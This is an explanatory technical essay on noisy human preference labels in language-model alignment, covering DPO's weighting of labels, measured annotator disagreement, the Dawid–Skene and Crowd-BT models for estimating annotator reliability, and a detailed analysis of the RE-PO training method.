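# Learning a consensus from noisy human preference labels to align language models

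## Preference labels, their errors, and how DPO learns from them

Language models learn first from large amounts of text. At that stage they can continue a document but often answer questions badly, so developers train them further on human comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one, and training makes answers like the chosen one more likely. The original form of this step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many of the recorded choices are wrong, and many more are open to dispute. One family of methods treats each choice as a noisy sign of a latent consensus, a preference that nobody observes directly. While the model trains, these methods estimate both the consensus and how reliable each annotator is.

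Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label that marks one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. In MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 pairs, one prompt is "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" The first answer discusses factors to consider in 356 words, while the second leaves the choice to personal preference in 53. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists this pair among those on which MultiPref's annotators disagreed.

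### Who produces the label

Crowdworkers and volunteers labelled the first general-purpose datasets, such as Anthropic's HH-RLHF (2022), under loose quality control. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), some makers of later datasets replaced people with GPT-4, while others kept people and trained them better. The paper's own dataset of 40,000 pairs drew on more than 6,400 annotators, who needed a relevant degree to label science questions and software work experience to label code. Each pair in MultiPref has two labels from people with a graduate degree in the field and two from ordinary crowdworkers, out of a pool of 227, according to *ResponseRank* (2025).

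Users also provide labels. On Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports collecting around 30,000 votes there in a month. A reward model, which is a network trained on earlier labels to score answers, can also label new pairs by comparing the two answers' scores.

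An "annotator" in this literature may be a person, a model or a rule that labels pairs without comparing the answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the preference data for Olmo 3, an open model from late 2025. In 125,000 pairs, a rule marked the answer from a large model (Qwen3-32B) as chosen and the answer from a tiny one (Qwen3-0.6B) as rejected. GPT judged another 125,000 pairs, and the remaining data were 10,000 multi-turn conversations. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), found that the rule-labelled and GPT-judged pairs brought different, complementary gains.

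### From labels to a training signal

Learning from labels requires some assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and sets the chance that answer y₁ beats answer y₂ at

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 2 gives 0.88, and a lead of 5 gives 0.993. Under this model, some labels go against the scores, more often when the scores are close. At a lead of 5, about seven in a thousand do.

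RLHF fits a reward model to the labels under this assumption and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. RLHF looks for the model that earns the highest average score, minus a penalty for drifting away from its starting point. For any given scores, that best model has a known form: its probability for an answer is proportional to the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β). Turning the equation round expresses the score through the two probabilities, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores, so the prompt term cancels. What remains is the margin

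S = β log( π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺) ) − β log( π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻) ).

Here y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one, π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer to prompt x, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the model as it stood at the start. The positive constant β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. S says how much more the model has come to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one, relative to the frozen copy. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) minimises the average over all pairs of the loss

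L = −log σ(S).

Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with strength β(1 − σ(S)). The factor 1 − σ(S) is how strongly a single label influences the update.

| Margin S | Probability the model gives to the label, σ(S) | Push, 1 − σ(S) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 5.007 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 2.127 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
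| 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so S is 0 and the factor is 0.5 for every label, right or wrong. Later, labels the model already agrees with have little effect on training, and those it contradicts dominate. When Rafailov and colleagues left the factor out, the language model could degenerate. The factor also makes sense when labels are clean, because a contradiction then marks something the model still has to learn.

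DPO weights each pair's gradient by σ(−S), where S is the implicit reward margin of the labelled winner over the loser. A strongly negative S means the model disagrees with the label, possibly because the annotator misclicked. The weight depends only on S, so it is the same whether the label or the model is wrong. A wrong label at S = −5 gets about 148 times the weight of a correct one at S = 5. If many annotators labelled the same pair and a fifth of them erred, the opposing gradients would balance when the margin for the correct response reached 1.39, where σ(S) = 0.8. The model would then prefer the correct response, but with too little confidence. However, training sets often have only one label per pair. In that case, only what the model has learned from similar pairs counteracts a wrong label, and a large model can fit the error.

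### Four ways for a label to be wrong

Label noise means recorded preferences that differ from the latent consensus. The term covers several phenomena that look the same in the data.

The simplest labelling error is a slip, such as a misclick or an answer read too fast. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) attributes most noise to similar external causes, such as distraction or deliberate tampering with the labels. Software can also introduce errors. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset labelled by GPT-4. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. Annotators often fail to notice when their choice is misrecorded. Wu had 50 people compare answers and then justify their choices. In four trials per person, Wu secretly presented the rejected answer as the chosen one, and participants missed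 91% of the 200 swaps. They could no longer see the two answers side by side, so this does not prove that they had no initial preference, but it does suggest that slips will go uncorrected.

Other annotators pay attention but lack the skill to judge well. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) examined replies that experts had found dismissive. In 48% of those conversations, at least one crowdworker read the reply as validating or understanding, while no two experts disagreed in this way. Machine annotators have also made such errors. In 2023 tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials on ten mathematics questions, and in 3 of 20 when given a reference solution.

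Some pairs are near-ties, where a careful and competent person might choose either answer. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), users compared answers to their own past queries, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They picked the same answer in 68% of 75 repeats. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much" better and 58.6% where they had said "slightly", not far above the 50% expected by chance. The sample is small, but these users were the best available authority on what they wanted. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a starker case from PRISM, a dataset of ratings out of 100. One annotator rated the same routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, so it is hard to say what the true label would be.

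The last source is real difference in taste or values. Zhang and colleagues sorted samples of disagreements by cause and found differing tastes in length in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, another human-labelled dataset. Errors in an answer, which some annotators miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample. They conclude that matters such as length, complexity or a vague prompt affect more than three quarters of disagreements. The samples were small, and the researchers categorised the disagreements themselves, with only moderate agreement (a kappa of just under 0.6, on a scale explained below). Even so, the results are evidence against treating every dissenting label as a mistake, and where people want different things there may be no single consensus to recover.

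### How much annotators disagree

Recent measurements of agreement between people vary widely, partly because they measure different things. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators each chose one of four labels for each item. All three agreed on 39.18% of items, exactly two agreed on 52.54%, and all three differed on 8.29%. On average, two annotators agreed 57% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. *TaP* (2025) found close to 80% agreement between people on 300 pairs. Wu's participants matched the HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. The dataset's own researchers had matched its annotators 63% of the time.

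Published agreement also depends heavily on how the labels were cleaned. It is commonly measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement; the weighted form used for preference data penalises opposite strong verdicts more than opposite mild ones. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), the raw labels, three to five per pair, had a kappa of 0.489. Keeping only the three closest labels for each pair, and dropping the 10% of pairs where even those three lay far apart, raised it to 0.843. Removing the 22% of pairs whose labels averaged zero raised it further to 0.878. The kappa of 0.890 for the later HelpSteer3 data was also calculated after outliers and contested pairs were removed. MultiPref, which keeps all its labels, has a kappa of 0.268. Zhang and colleagues found that its annotators diverged on 39% of pairs, even without counting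 cases where everyone's preference was slight.

Language models agree with each other far more than people do, above 90% of the time in *TaP*. This agreement can overstate their accuracy, because models can share a bias. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases, and most of the judges they tested favoured whichever answer came first. Human errors can also lean in one direction, and collecting more labels would not average such errors out. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half.

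### The figure of 20 to 40 percent

Papers on robust preference training tend to summarize label noise with a single range. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for estimating the consensus during training, states that often between 20% and 40% of pairs may be corrupted or inconsistent. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) gives the same range for open datasets. Both cite *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024).

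Gao and colleagues compiled a table of rates from other papers, covering human labels, AI labels and reward models, and called these rates noise rather than measuring noise themselves. The range for human labels, 19–37%, comes from a single study by Zheng and colleagues. In that study, two people agreed on 81% of comparisons when neither declared a tie and on 63% when ties counted as a third verdict, so they disagreed on 19% and 37%. The labellers were 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom Zheng and colleagues describe as experts, although Gao and colleagues attribute the labels to crowdworkers.

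Subtracting the agreement rate from 100% to get an error rate is a bigger problem than the mix-up over whose agreement was measured. The disagreement rate between two people equals an error rate only if one of them is always right. If every comparison has a correct answer and each person independently picks it with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 81% agreement implies an error rate of about 11%. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the true rate is higher. The upper figure, 37%, also counts as noise every case where one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. The rate also depends on which answers people compare. GPT-4's agreement with humans rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in strength between the two competing models widened. "20 to 40 percent" is best read as a rough range of disagreement in a few datasets up to early 2024.

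Gao and colleagues measured the damage from label noise they added themselves. They trained T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model that was small even then, to summarise Reddit posts and to answer as a helpful assistant. They used a larger model, with 11 billion parameters, as the "gold" reward model and defined its preferences as correct. For each prompt they sampled eight answers, grouped them into four pairs, labelled the pairs with the gold model, and corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels. They did this by flipping labels at random, by drawing them from a Bradley–Terry model so that errors were more common on pairs with similar gold scores, or by adding random error to the gold scores. They also used the gold model to evaluate the results of DPO training. The win rate is the share of test prompts on which the trained model's answer scored higher than that of the model before DPO.

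Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. At 45% noise the trained model still won more than half the time, and at 50%, where labels carry no information, it did worse than before training. The three kinds of noise did similar harm. The abstract's warning that ten points of noise can lower the win rate by thirty points therefore holds only for noise levels above the 20–40% it gives as typical.

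Neither a larger β nor more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) generally helped against label noise. Discarding pairs with close gold scores helped against the second and third kinds of noise, even at a threshold that removed over half the data. It did not help against random flips, because these affect clear and close pairs alike. The filter also required the gold scores, which are not available in practice.

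Later experiments complicate the finding that only the amount of noise matters. Wu flipped 30% of HH-RLHF labels before training reward models. Flipping the labels of the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping those with the largest margins left it mostly intact. The two results are compatible because Gao and colleagues' noise made the labels of close pairs unpredictable, whereas Wu's reversed them consistently. The effect of noise also depends on the original dataset. In tests by Zhang, Jing and colleagues, flipping 20% of the labels in Skywork-Reward, a curated dataset, lowered a reward model's accuracy on an outside benchmark from 83.9% to 69.4%. Flipping 20% of the labels in HH-RLHF lowered it only from 66.5% to 65.8%, perhaps because there was less signal to lose.

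A single noise rate leaves out most of what a training method needs, above all which labels are wrong. Methods that estimate a consensus try to identify the wrong labels individually. They assume that each pair has a hidden true preference and treat the recorded label as evidence of it. In Cao and colleagues' version, annotator k reports the hidden preference with probability η_k, the annotator's reliability, and otherwise reports its opposite. When a label contradicts a confident model, either the model or the annotator may be wrong, and the annotator's record on other pairs helps determine which. Because the annotators' reliabilities are also unknown at the start, the method has to estimate them together with the hidden preferences. Statisticians have had a procedure for this problem, expectation-maximization (EM), since the 1970s.

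## Dawid–Skene and Crowd-BT: estimating a consensus from unreliable annotators

Doctors often disagree about the same patient, and the correct assessment may never be known. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates without knowing it. Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (2004) reprint Dawid and Skene's data in *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data*. Five anaesthetists read forms describing 45 patients and rated each patient's fitness for a general anaesthetic on a scale from 1 to 4. One of them rated every patient three times, some weeks apart, and gave inconsistent ratings for 13 of the 45.

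Taking the most common rating for each patient weights every anaesthetist equally. Careful anaesthetists should count for more, but identifying them seems to require the true ratings, which nobody has. Dawid and Skene's method starts with a guess at either the true ratings or each anaesthetist's accuracy, computes the other from it, and then keeps updating each from the other.

### The confusion matrix and the two steps

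The Dawid–Skene model gives each annotator k a confusion matrix. Its entry C_k(t, r) is the probability that the annotator reports r when the truth is t, so each row adds to 1. The matrix can represent a consistent bias as well as carelessness. A doctor who always swaps grades 1 and 2 is wrong about every patient with those grades, yet anyone who knows the habit can recover the truth. Conversely, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, describe an annotator who answers "1" nine times in ten whatever the truth is. If 90% of cases are 1s, this annotator is right 82% of the time but provides no information about any particular case.

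The E-step estimates the truth from the current matrices. For each case i and each possible truth t, it computes

q_i(t) ∝ p(t) × ∏_k C_k(t, y_ik).

Here p(t) is the overall frequency of t, y_ik is annotator k's answer, and the product is over everyone who labelled the case. Dividing by the sum over all t turns the results into probabilities. Multiplying the annotators' probabilities is valid only if their errors are independent given the true answer. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this independence the model's key assumption.

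The M-step then re-estimates the matrices, counting uncertain cases as fractions. A patient whose true label is 2 with probability 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a true-2 case. The new C_k(t, r) is the number of true-t cases that annotator k labelled r, divided by the total number of true-t cases that annotator k labelled. The new p(t) is the average of q_i(t) over all cases.

Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977) had set out the general procedure two years earlier in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*. They proved that the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under the current estimates, never falls from one round to the next. The E-step in effect constructs a curve that touches the log-likelihood at the current estimates and lies on or below it everywhere else. Any move that raises the curve therefore raises the log-likelihood by at least as much. The M-step only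 has to reach a higher point on the curve, not the highest, which helps when the parameters are the weights of a large network.

### A worked example

Suppose the two possible answers, X and Y, are equally likely in advance, and each annotator is as likely to mistake X for Y as Y for X. Each annotator's confusion matrix then reduces to one number, the reliability η, which is the probability that the annotator's vote is correct. A vote for X multiplies the odds of X by that annotator's η/(1 − η), and a vote for Y divides the odds by the same amount.

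Say Ana has reliability 0.9, while Ben and Cleo each have 0.6. Ana votes X and the other two vote Y. The odds of X are 9 × (0.4/0.6)² = 4, so X has probability 0.8 even though it lost the vote two to one. Six annotators like Ben would have to vote Y to overturn Ana's answer.

The table extends this to four made-up items, with the three reliabilities as the current estimates.

| Item | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Odds of X | Probability of X |
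|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Y | 4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | X | X | Y | 9 | 0.90 |
| 3 | X | X | Y | 9 | 0.90 |
| 4 | X | X | X | 20.25 | 0.95 |

That was the E-step. In the M-step, each annotator's new reliability is the average probability that their answers were correct:

- Ana: (0.80 + 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.95) / 4 = 0.89
- Ben: (0.20 + 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.95) / 4 = 0.74
- Cleo: (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.95) / 4 = 0.34

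Cleo's estimated reliability is now below 0.5, so her vote for Y counts as evidence for X. In the next E-step, the probability of X on item 1 rises to 0.85. Further rounds move the three reliabilities towards 1, 0.75 and 0.25.

EM can reach a different solution from a different starting point. If we start by treating the majority answers as certain, item 1 becomes a Y, and the estimated reliabilities are 0.75 for Ana, 1 for Ben and 0.5 for Cleo. Because Ben's estimated reliability is 1, the next E-step returns the same answers and the procedure stops, even though the votes are about 1.7 times as probable under the other solution. EM guarantees only that the likelihood never decreases, although Dawid and Skene called it "slow but sure". In *Spectral Methods meet EM*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) addressed this by computing the starting point with a separate algebraic method and using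 EM only to refine it. They proved that the combination converges at the best possible rate, up to a logarithmic factor.

### Why repeated labels reveal reliability

When each case has only one label, we cannot separate the annotator's errors from the facts. If one doctor calls 60% of patients fit, it may be that 60% are fit and the doctor never errs, or that all of them are fit and the doctor is wrong 40% of the time. Swartz and colleagues show that a continuum of such explanations fits equally well, however many patients the doctor sees.

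Overlapping labels help because agreement between annotators is observable. In the two-answer case, if a_jk is the rate at which annotators j and k agree, then

2a_jk − 1 = (2η_j − 1)(2η_k − 1).

Two annotators give one equation with two unknowns. Three annotators give three equations with three unknowns, and solving them gives

(2η₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

With reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, Ana agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and the other two agree with each other 52% of the time. The right-hand side is 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so without knowing any true answers, we can tell that 2η₁ − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8, and Ana's reliability is either 0.9 or 0.1. Two annotators can be enough in special circumstances. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two medical tests suffice if doctors apply both to two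 populations with different rates of the disease.

More data cannot settle the remaining choice between 0.9 and 0.1, because flipping every true answer and replacing every η with 1 − η leaves the probability of the recorded votes unchanged. Choosing between them requires an outside assumption, usually that annotators are right more often than wrong. Passonneau and Carpenter note that the model cannot separate "the truth from the lies" if too many annotators are adversarial, although they saw no sign of this in their own data.

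Correlated errors do damage that is harder to detect. Suppose Cleo stops working and copies Ben, who is still right 60% of the time. They now agree on everything, while Ana agrees with each of them 58% of the time, as before. The same equations give Ben and Cleo a reliability of 1 and Ana a reliability of 0.58, so the best annotator appears barely better than chance and the copied errors appear correct. Hard cases and shared biases, such as the one language models have shown towards the first answer, can have the same effect without any copying.

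Small samples are another weakness. Ben and Cleo's true agreement rate of 52% is barely above chance, and estimating it with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 2,500 shared items. Dawid and Skene estimated 63 numbers from 315 ratings, and Swartz and colleagues consider the resulting certainty unrealistic. Patient 36 received four 3s and three 4s, yet EM gave grade 4 a probability of 1.00. When Swartz and colleagues added prior assumptions about how often doctors err, grade 3 became more likely, with a probability between 0.60 and 0.98 depending on the assumptions.

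Many more labels make the estimates steadier. Passonneau and Carpenter paid crowdworkers to decide which dictionary sense of a word each sentence used, for 45 words with about 1,000 sentences each, and collected 20 to 25 labels per sentence. For 42 of the words, 80% of the estimated answers had a probability above 0.99. Those probabilities assume that annotators make errors independently, and the model does not account for the difficulty of individual sentences. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, proved that under the model's assumptions, a version of the procedure has an exponentially small error rate, and that no method can improve on the exponent.

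### Crowd-BT: scores in place of a fixed truth

Dawid and Skene's model treats every item separately, so learning about one patient says nothing direct about another. Comparisons have more structure. If text A is harder than B and B is harder than C, then A is probably harder than C. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, combined this structure with annotator reliability in a model they named Crowd-BT. Each object i has a Bradley–Terry score s_i, each annotator k has a reliability η_k, and

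P(annotator k prefers i to j) = η_k σ(s_i − s_j) + (1 − η_k) σ(s_j − s_i).

The first term is the probability that i is truly preferable and the annotator reports it correctly, and the second is the probability that j is preferable and the annotator gets it wrong. At η_k = 1, the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. At η_k = 0.5, it gives 0.5 whatever the scores are, so the annotator's labels have no effect on the ranking. Below 0.5, a vote for i raises the estimated score of j. The probability of a correct label is close to η_k when the scores are far apart, and falls to 0.5 for every annotator when the scores are equal.

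Chen and colleagues maximised the likelihood directly instead of using EM, alternating between improving the scores with the reliabilities fixed and improving the reliabilities with the scores fixed. They started every reliability at 1 because they assumed that most annotators are good. They also added an imaginary object that each real object beats once and loses to once. Without it, the scores of a group of objects that never lost to the rest could grow towards infinity.

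They first tested the method on simulated data with 100 objects, 400 random pairs, and ten labels per pair from a pool of 100 annotators. They measured accuracy as the share of all object pairs that the estimated scores put in the right order.

| Average reliability | Plain Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, starting at 1 | Crowd-BT, starting from five known pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.909 | 0.882 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
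| 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| 0.500 | 0.542 | 0.849 | 0.850 |
| 0.333 | 0.171 | 0.109 | 0.897 |
| 0.166 | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.878 |

Modelling annotator reliability helps little when the annotators are good. It helps more as they get worse, until most of them are wrong more often than right and the ranking is reversed because of the mirror-image ambiguity. Testing each annotator on just five pairs with known answers gave the procedure a rough starting estimate of reliability, which was enough to correct the reversal. The good result at an average reliability of exactly 0.5 was probably partly luck, since neither direction is favoured on average at that point. The plain model's 0.542 suggests that this particular draw of annotators was right slightly more often than wrong.

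On real data, Crowd-BT was only modestly better than plain Bradley–Terry. Chen and colleagues asked 624 crowdworkers which of two passages was harder to read, and collected 12,728 comparisons of 491 documents with known grade levels. With each method at its best setting, Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly, against 68.2% for plain Bradley–Terry. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting Bradley–Terry gave at most 67.0%, perhaps because a 3–2 vote then counts as much as a 5–0 vote. About half the crowdworkers had an estimated reliability close to 1, so there were few bad labels to correct. Some of those estimates may be too high, since they rest on only about 20 judgments per person.

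### One label per pair

Another simulation by Chen and colleagues is directly relevant to language models. They kept the total at 4,000 labels and the average reliability at 0.667, and varied the number of labels per pair. Crowd-BT's accuracy was 0.793 with 200 pairs labelled 20 times each and 0.893 with 400 pairs labelled ten times each. It was highest, at 0.955, with 4,000 pairs labelled once each. In that case, the estimated reliabilities still had a correlation of 0.956 with the true ones, although no two annotators had judged the same pair.

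Objects now recurred across comparisons, instead of the same pair being labeled repeatedly. With 100 objects and 4,000 comparisons, each object appeared in 80 comparisons on average, so other comparisons involving the same objects showed whether a given label was plausible.

Preference data for language models often have neither several votes per pair nor answers that recur across pairs. Where several people have voted on each pair, Dawid and Skene's method still works, and *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies their confusion matrices to the votes before training. Cao and colleagues, however, designed RE-PO for records that list a single annotator per pair. The two answers usually belong to one prompt and may never appear in another comparison, so a separate score for each answer, as in Crowd-BT, could rest on a single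 label. RE-PO instead computes the scores from the language model being trained, which uses the same weights for every pair. Evidence about an annotator can then carry over from one prompt to another only as far as the model generalises between them.

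## RE-PO: inferring wrong labels while the language model is trained

RE-PO checks each training label against what the language model has learned from other pairs. When the model strongly favours the answer the annotator rejected, RE-PO gives the label less weight. The size of the reduction depends on the annotator's estimated reliability, which RE-PO updates during training.

Cao and colleagues, from MIT, Tsinghua University and the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, have published the method under three names. They posted the paper on 29 September 2025 as Robust Preference Optimization and renamed it Latent Collective Preference Optimization (LCPO) two days later. By 5 December they had renamed it Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization (RE-PO) and dropped the language of a collective consensus. It appeared as RE-PO at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

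The claims in the abstract also became more careful. In the December 2025 abstract, RE-PO "consistently" improves four existing training methods, which the conference abstract changes to "generally". Cao and colleagues linked the method to arbitrary preference losses in the December abstract. In the conference abstract, they link it to a broad class of losses and limit the exact correspondence to those that are already log-probabilities, such as DPO's. They also state there that their theorem about recovering the true reliability of annotators assumes training on all the data at once. The December abstract omitted this condition, although the body of the LCPO version had already included it.

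### From a label to a confidence

Each record in the data consists of a prompt, a chosen answer, a rejected answer and the identity of the annotator, k. RE-PO adds a hidden variable z, which is 1 if the label agrees with the latent consensus and 0 if it reports the opposite. Two quantities determine how likely each case is. One is p, the probability the language model currently gives to the chosen answer being the preferable one. In DPO this is σ(S), the logistic function of the margin. The other is the annotator's reliability η, which RE-PO assumes to be the same for every pair that the annotator labels. The probability of the recorded label is then

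P(label) = pη + (1 − p)(1 − η).

This is the Crowd-BT formula, except that the language model's margin replaces the difference between two stored scores.

The E-step applies Bayes' rule to find the label confidence, the probability that z is 1 given the label:

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

The annotator's label multiplies the model's odds for the chosen answer by η/(1 − η), which is 9 when the reliability η is 0.9. If the model gives the chosen answer a probability p of 0.8, w is 0.72/0.74, or 0.97. At p = 0.5, the model has no preference, so w equals the annotator's reliability, 0.9. At p = 0.1, the model's evidence against the label exactly cancels the annotator's evidence for it, and w is 0.5. At p = 0.05, w falls to 0.32.

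The value of w can depend heavily on who gave the label. In the earlier example, Ana's reliability is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.6. When the model gives a label a probability of 0.1, w is 0.5 if the label came from Ana and 0.14 if it came from Ben.

Many datasets, including the data in RE-PO's main experiments, do not record who labelled what, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as the work of one virtual annotator. They justify this by correctly noting that a pool of annotators has a well-defined average reliability, but the average discards the differences between people. If Ana and Ben each supplied half the labels, the virtual annotator would have a reliability of 0.75, and the label above would get a w of 0.25 whichever of them had produced it. With a single η, w depends only on S, so RE-PO ranks labels from most to least trustworthy by the model's margins and cannot use an annotator's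 track record to correct the model's judgement.

### Refitting the model and the annotators

If z were known, the log-likelihood of the data would split into a part that involves only the language model and a part that involves only the annotators. EM puts w in the place of z, so the M-step can treat the two parts separately. For the language model, it minimises

L_w = −w log σ(S) − (1 − w) log σ(−S).

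The first term is the DPO loss for the recorded label, and the second is the loss for the same pair with the label swapped. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), which proposes a later related method, accordingly describes RE-PO as reweighting the observed and reversed directions.

The M-step has an exact solution for the annotators' reliabilities. The new η for annotator k is the average of w over all of that annotator's labels, just as in the Dawid–Skene example. An annotator who gave only the four labels worked out above, with confidences of 0.97, 0.90, 0.50 and 0.32, would get a new reliability of 0.67.

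Textbook EM would finish retraining the language model before each new E-step, which would be very expensive. RE-PO works in mini-batches, small groups of pairs that each produce one update. For each batch it computes w with the current model and takes one gradient step on L_w. It also moves the reliability part of the way towards the batch's average confidence:

η_k ← (1 − α) η_k + α × (average w of annotator k's labels in the batch).

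Cao and colleagues start η at 0.9 and set α to 0.1. The four labels would then lower η from 0.9 to 0.88. If the annotator had only one label in the batch and its w was 0.1, η would fall to 0.82. The weight of the starting value halves about every seven updates, so the estimate follows recent batches closely. Statisticians have used such running updates for decades. *Online EM Algorithm for Latent Data Models* (2007) replaces the E-step with one and traces the version with a fixed step size back to 1991. Full-data EM never lowers the likelihood, but a running update can, because a step that improves the fit to one batch can worsen the fit to the rest. Cao and colleagues prove that repeated updates on the full data would converge to the true reliability if the model's probabilities were already exactly right.

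At the start of training, RE-PO has no information about which labels are wrong, because the model and its frozen copy are identical. For every label, p is 0.5 and w equals η. The average of w is therefore also η, so the update leaves η unchanged. Until the margins spread out, RE-PO behaves like DPO with a slightly smaller gradient and treats right and wrong labels alike.

### RE-PO mutes doubtful labels but does not reverse them

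Cao and colleagues describe a low w as flipping the direction of training, so that the model learns the opposite of what the annotator recorded. When w is below 0.5, the swapped label has the larger weight in L_w, but the direction also depends on the margin, because each term's effect depends on it.

In the first term, the recorded label pushes S up with strength w(1 − p). In the second, the swapped label pushes S down with strength (1 − w)p. The difference between them is

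w(1 − p) − (1 − w)p = w − p.

So the direction depends on whether w is above p, and 0.5 plays no special part. Substituting the formula for w gives

w − p = p(1 − p)(2η − 1) / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

Every factor on the right is positive when η is above 0.5. A label from someone who is right more often than wrong is evidence for the chosen answer, so it always raises the model's probability. At p = 0.05, the label raises it to 0.32. The label is then still more likely wrong than right, but the gradient step moves the model towards it.

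The table compares the push on S in DPO and in RE-PO, at a reliability of 0.9.

| Model's probability for the label, p | Margin S | Confidence w | DPO push, 1 − p | RE-PO push, w − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | −1.10 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | −2.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | −2.94 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | −4.60 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

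DPO gives a label more weight the more the model disagrees with it. In RE-PO, the weight peaks at p = 0.25 and then falls towards zero as disagreement grows. A wrong label at S = −5 has about 148 times the weight of a correct one at S = 5 in DPO, but 8.5 times in RE-PO, where the ratio cannot exceed 9 at this reliability.

When η is below 0.5, the direction of the push reverses for all of that annotator's labels, including those that match the model's preferences. With η at 0.3 and p at 0.8, for example, w is 0.63 and the push is −0.17. η falls below 0.5 only if the average confidence in the annotator's labels is below one half, so the model's preferences must conflict with many of those labels.

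So with a reliable annotator, only what the model has learned from other pairs can make it prefer the rejected answer. For example, a group of very similar pairs might include one with the wrong label, while the model gives the better answer in each pair a probability of 0.95. The wrong label then affects training as much as 19 correct ones in DPO, but only as much as about six in RE-PO. RE-PO therefore needs fewer correct labels to outweigh a wrong one, but it still needs them, and the model has to treat the pairs as similar.

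RE-PO slows the memorising of wrong labels that have no such neighbours, but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a model is flexible enough to fit one pair without affecting any other, and starts with a probability p of 0.05 for the wrong label. The E-step multiplies the odds by 9, which gives a w of 0.32, and a complete M-step raises p to match it. Repeating the two steps raises w to 0.81 and then to 0.97.

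Cao and colleagues trained for a single epoch (one pass through the data), which limits the problem. Each pair contributes one gradient step, and the w used in that step comes from a model that has not yet learned from that pair's label. It therefore reflects only the other pairs, as a check on the label should. But the model never returns to the labels in the first batches, when every w was close to 0.9. Wrong labels in those batches affect the model almost as much as correct ones, and which labels come early depends on how the data is shuffled.

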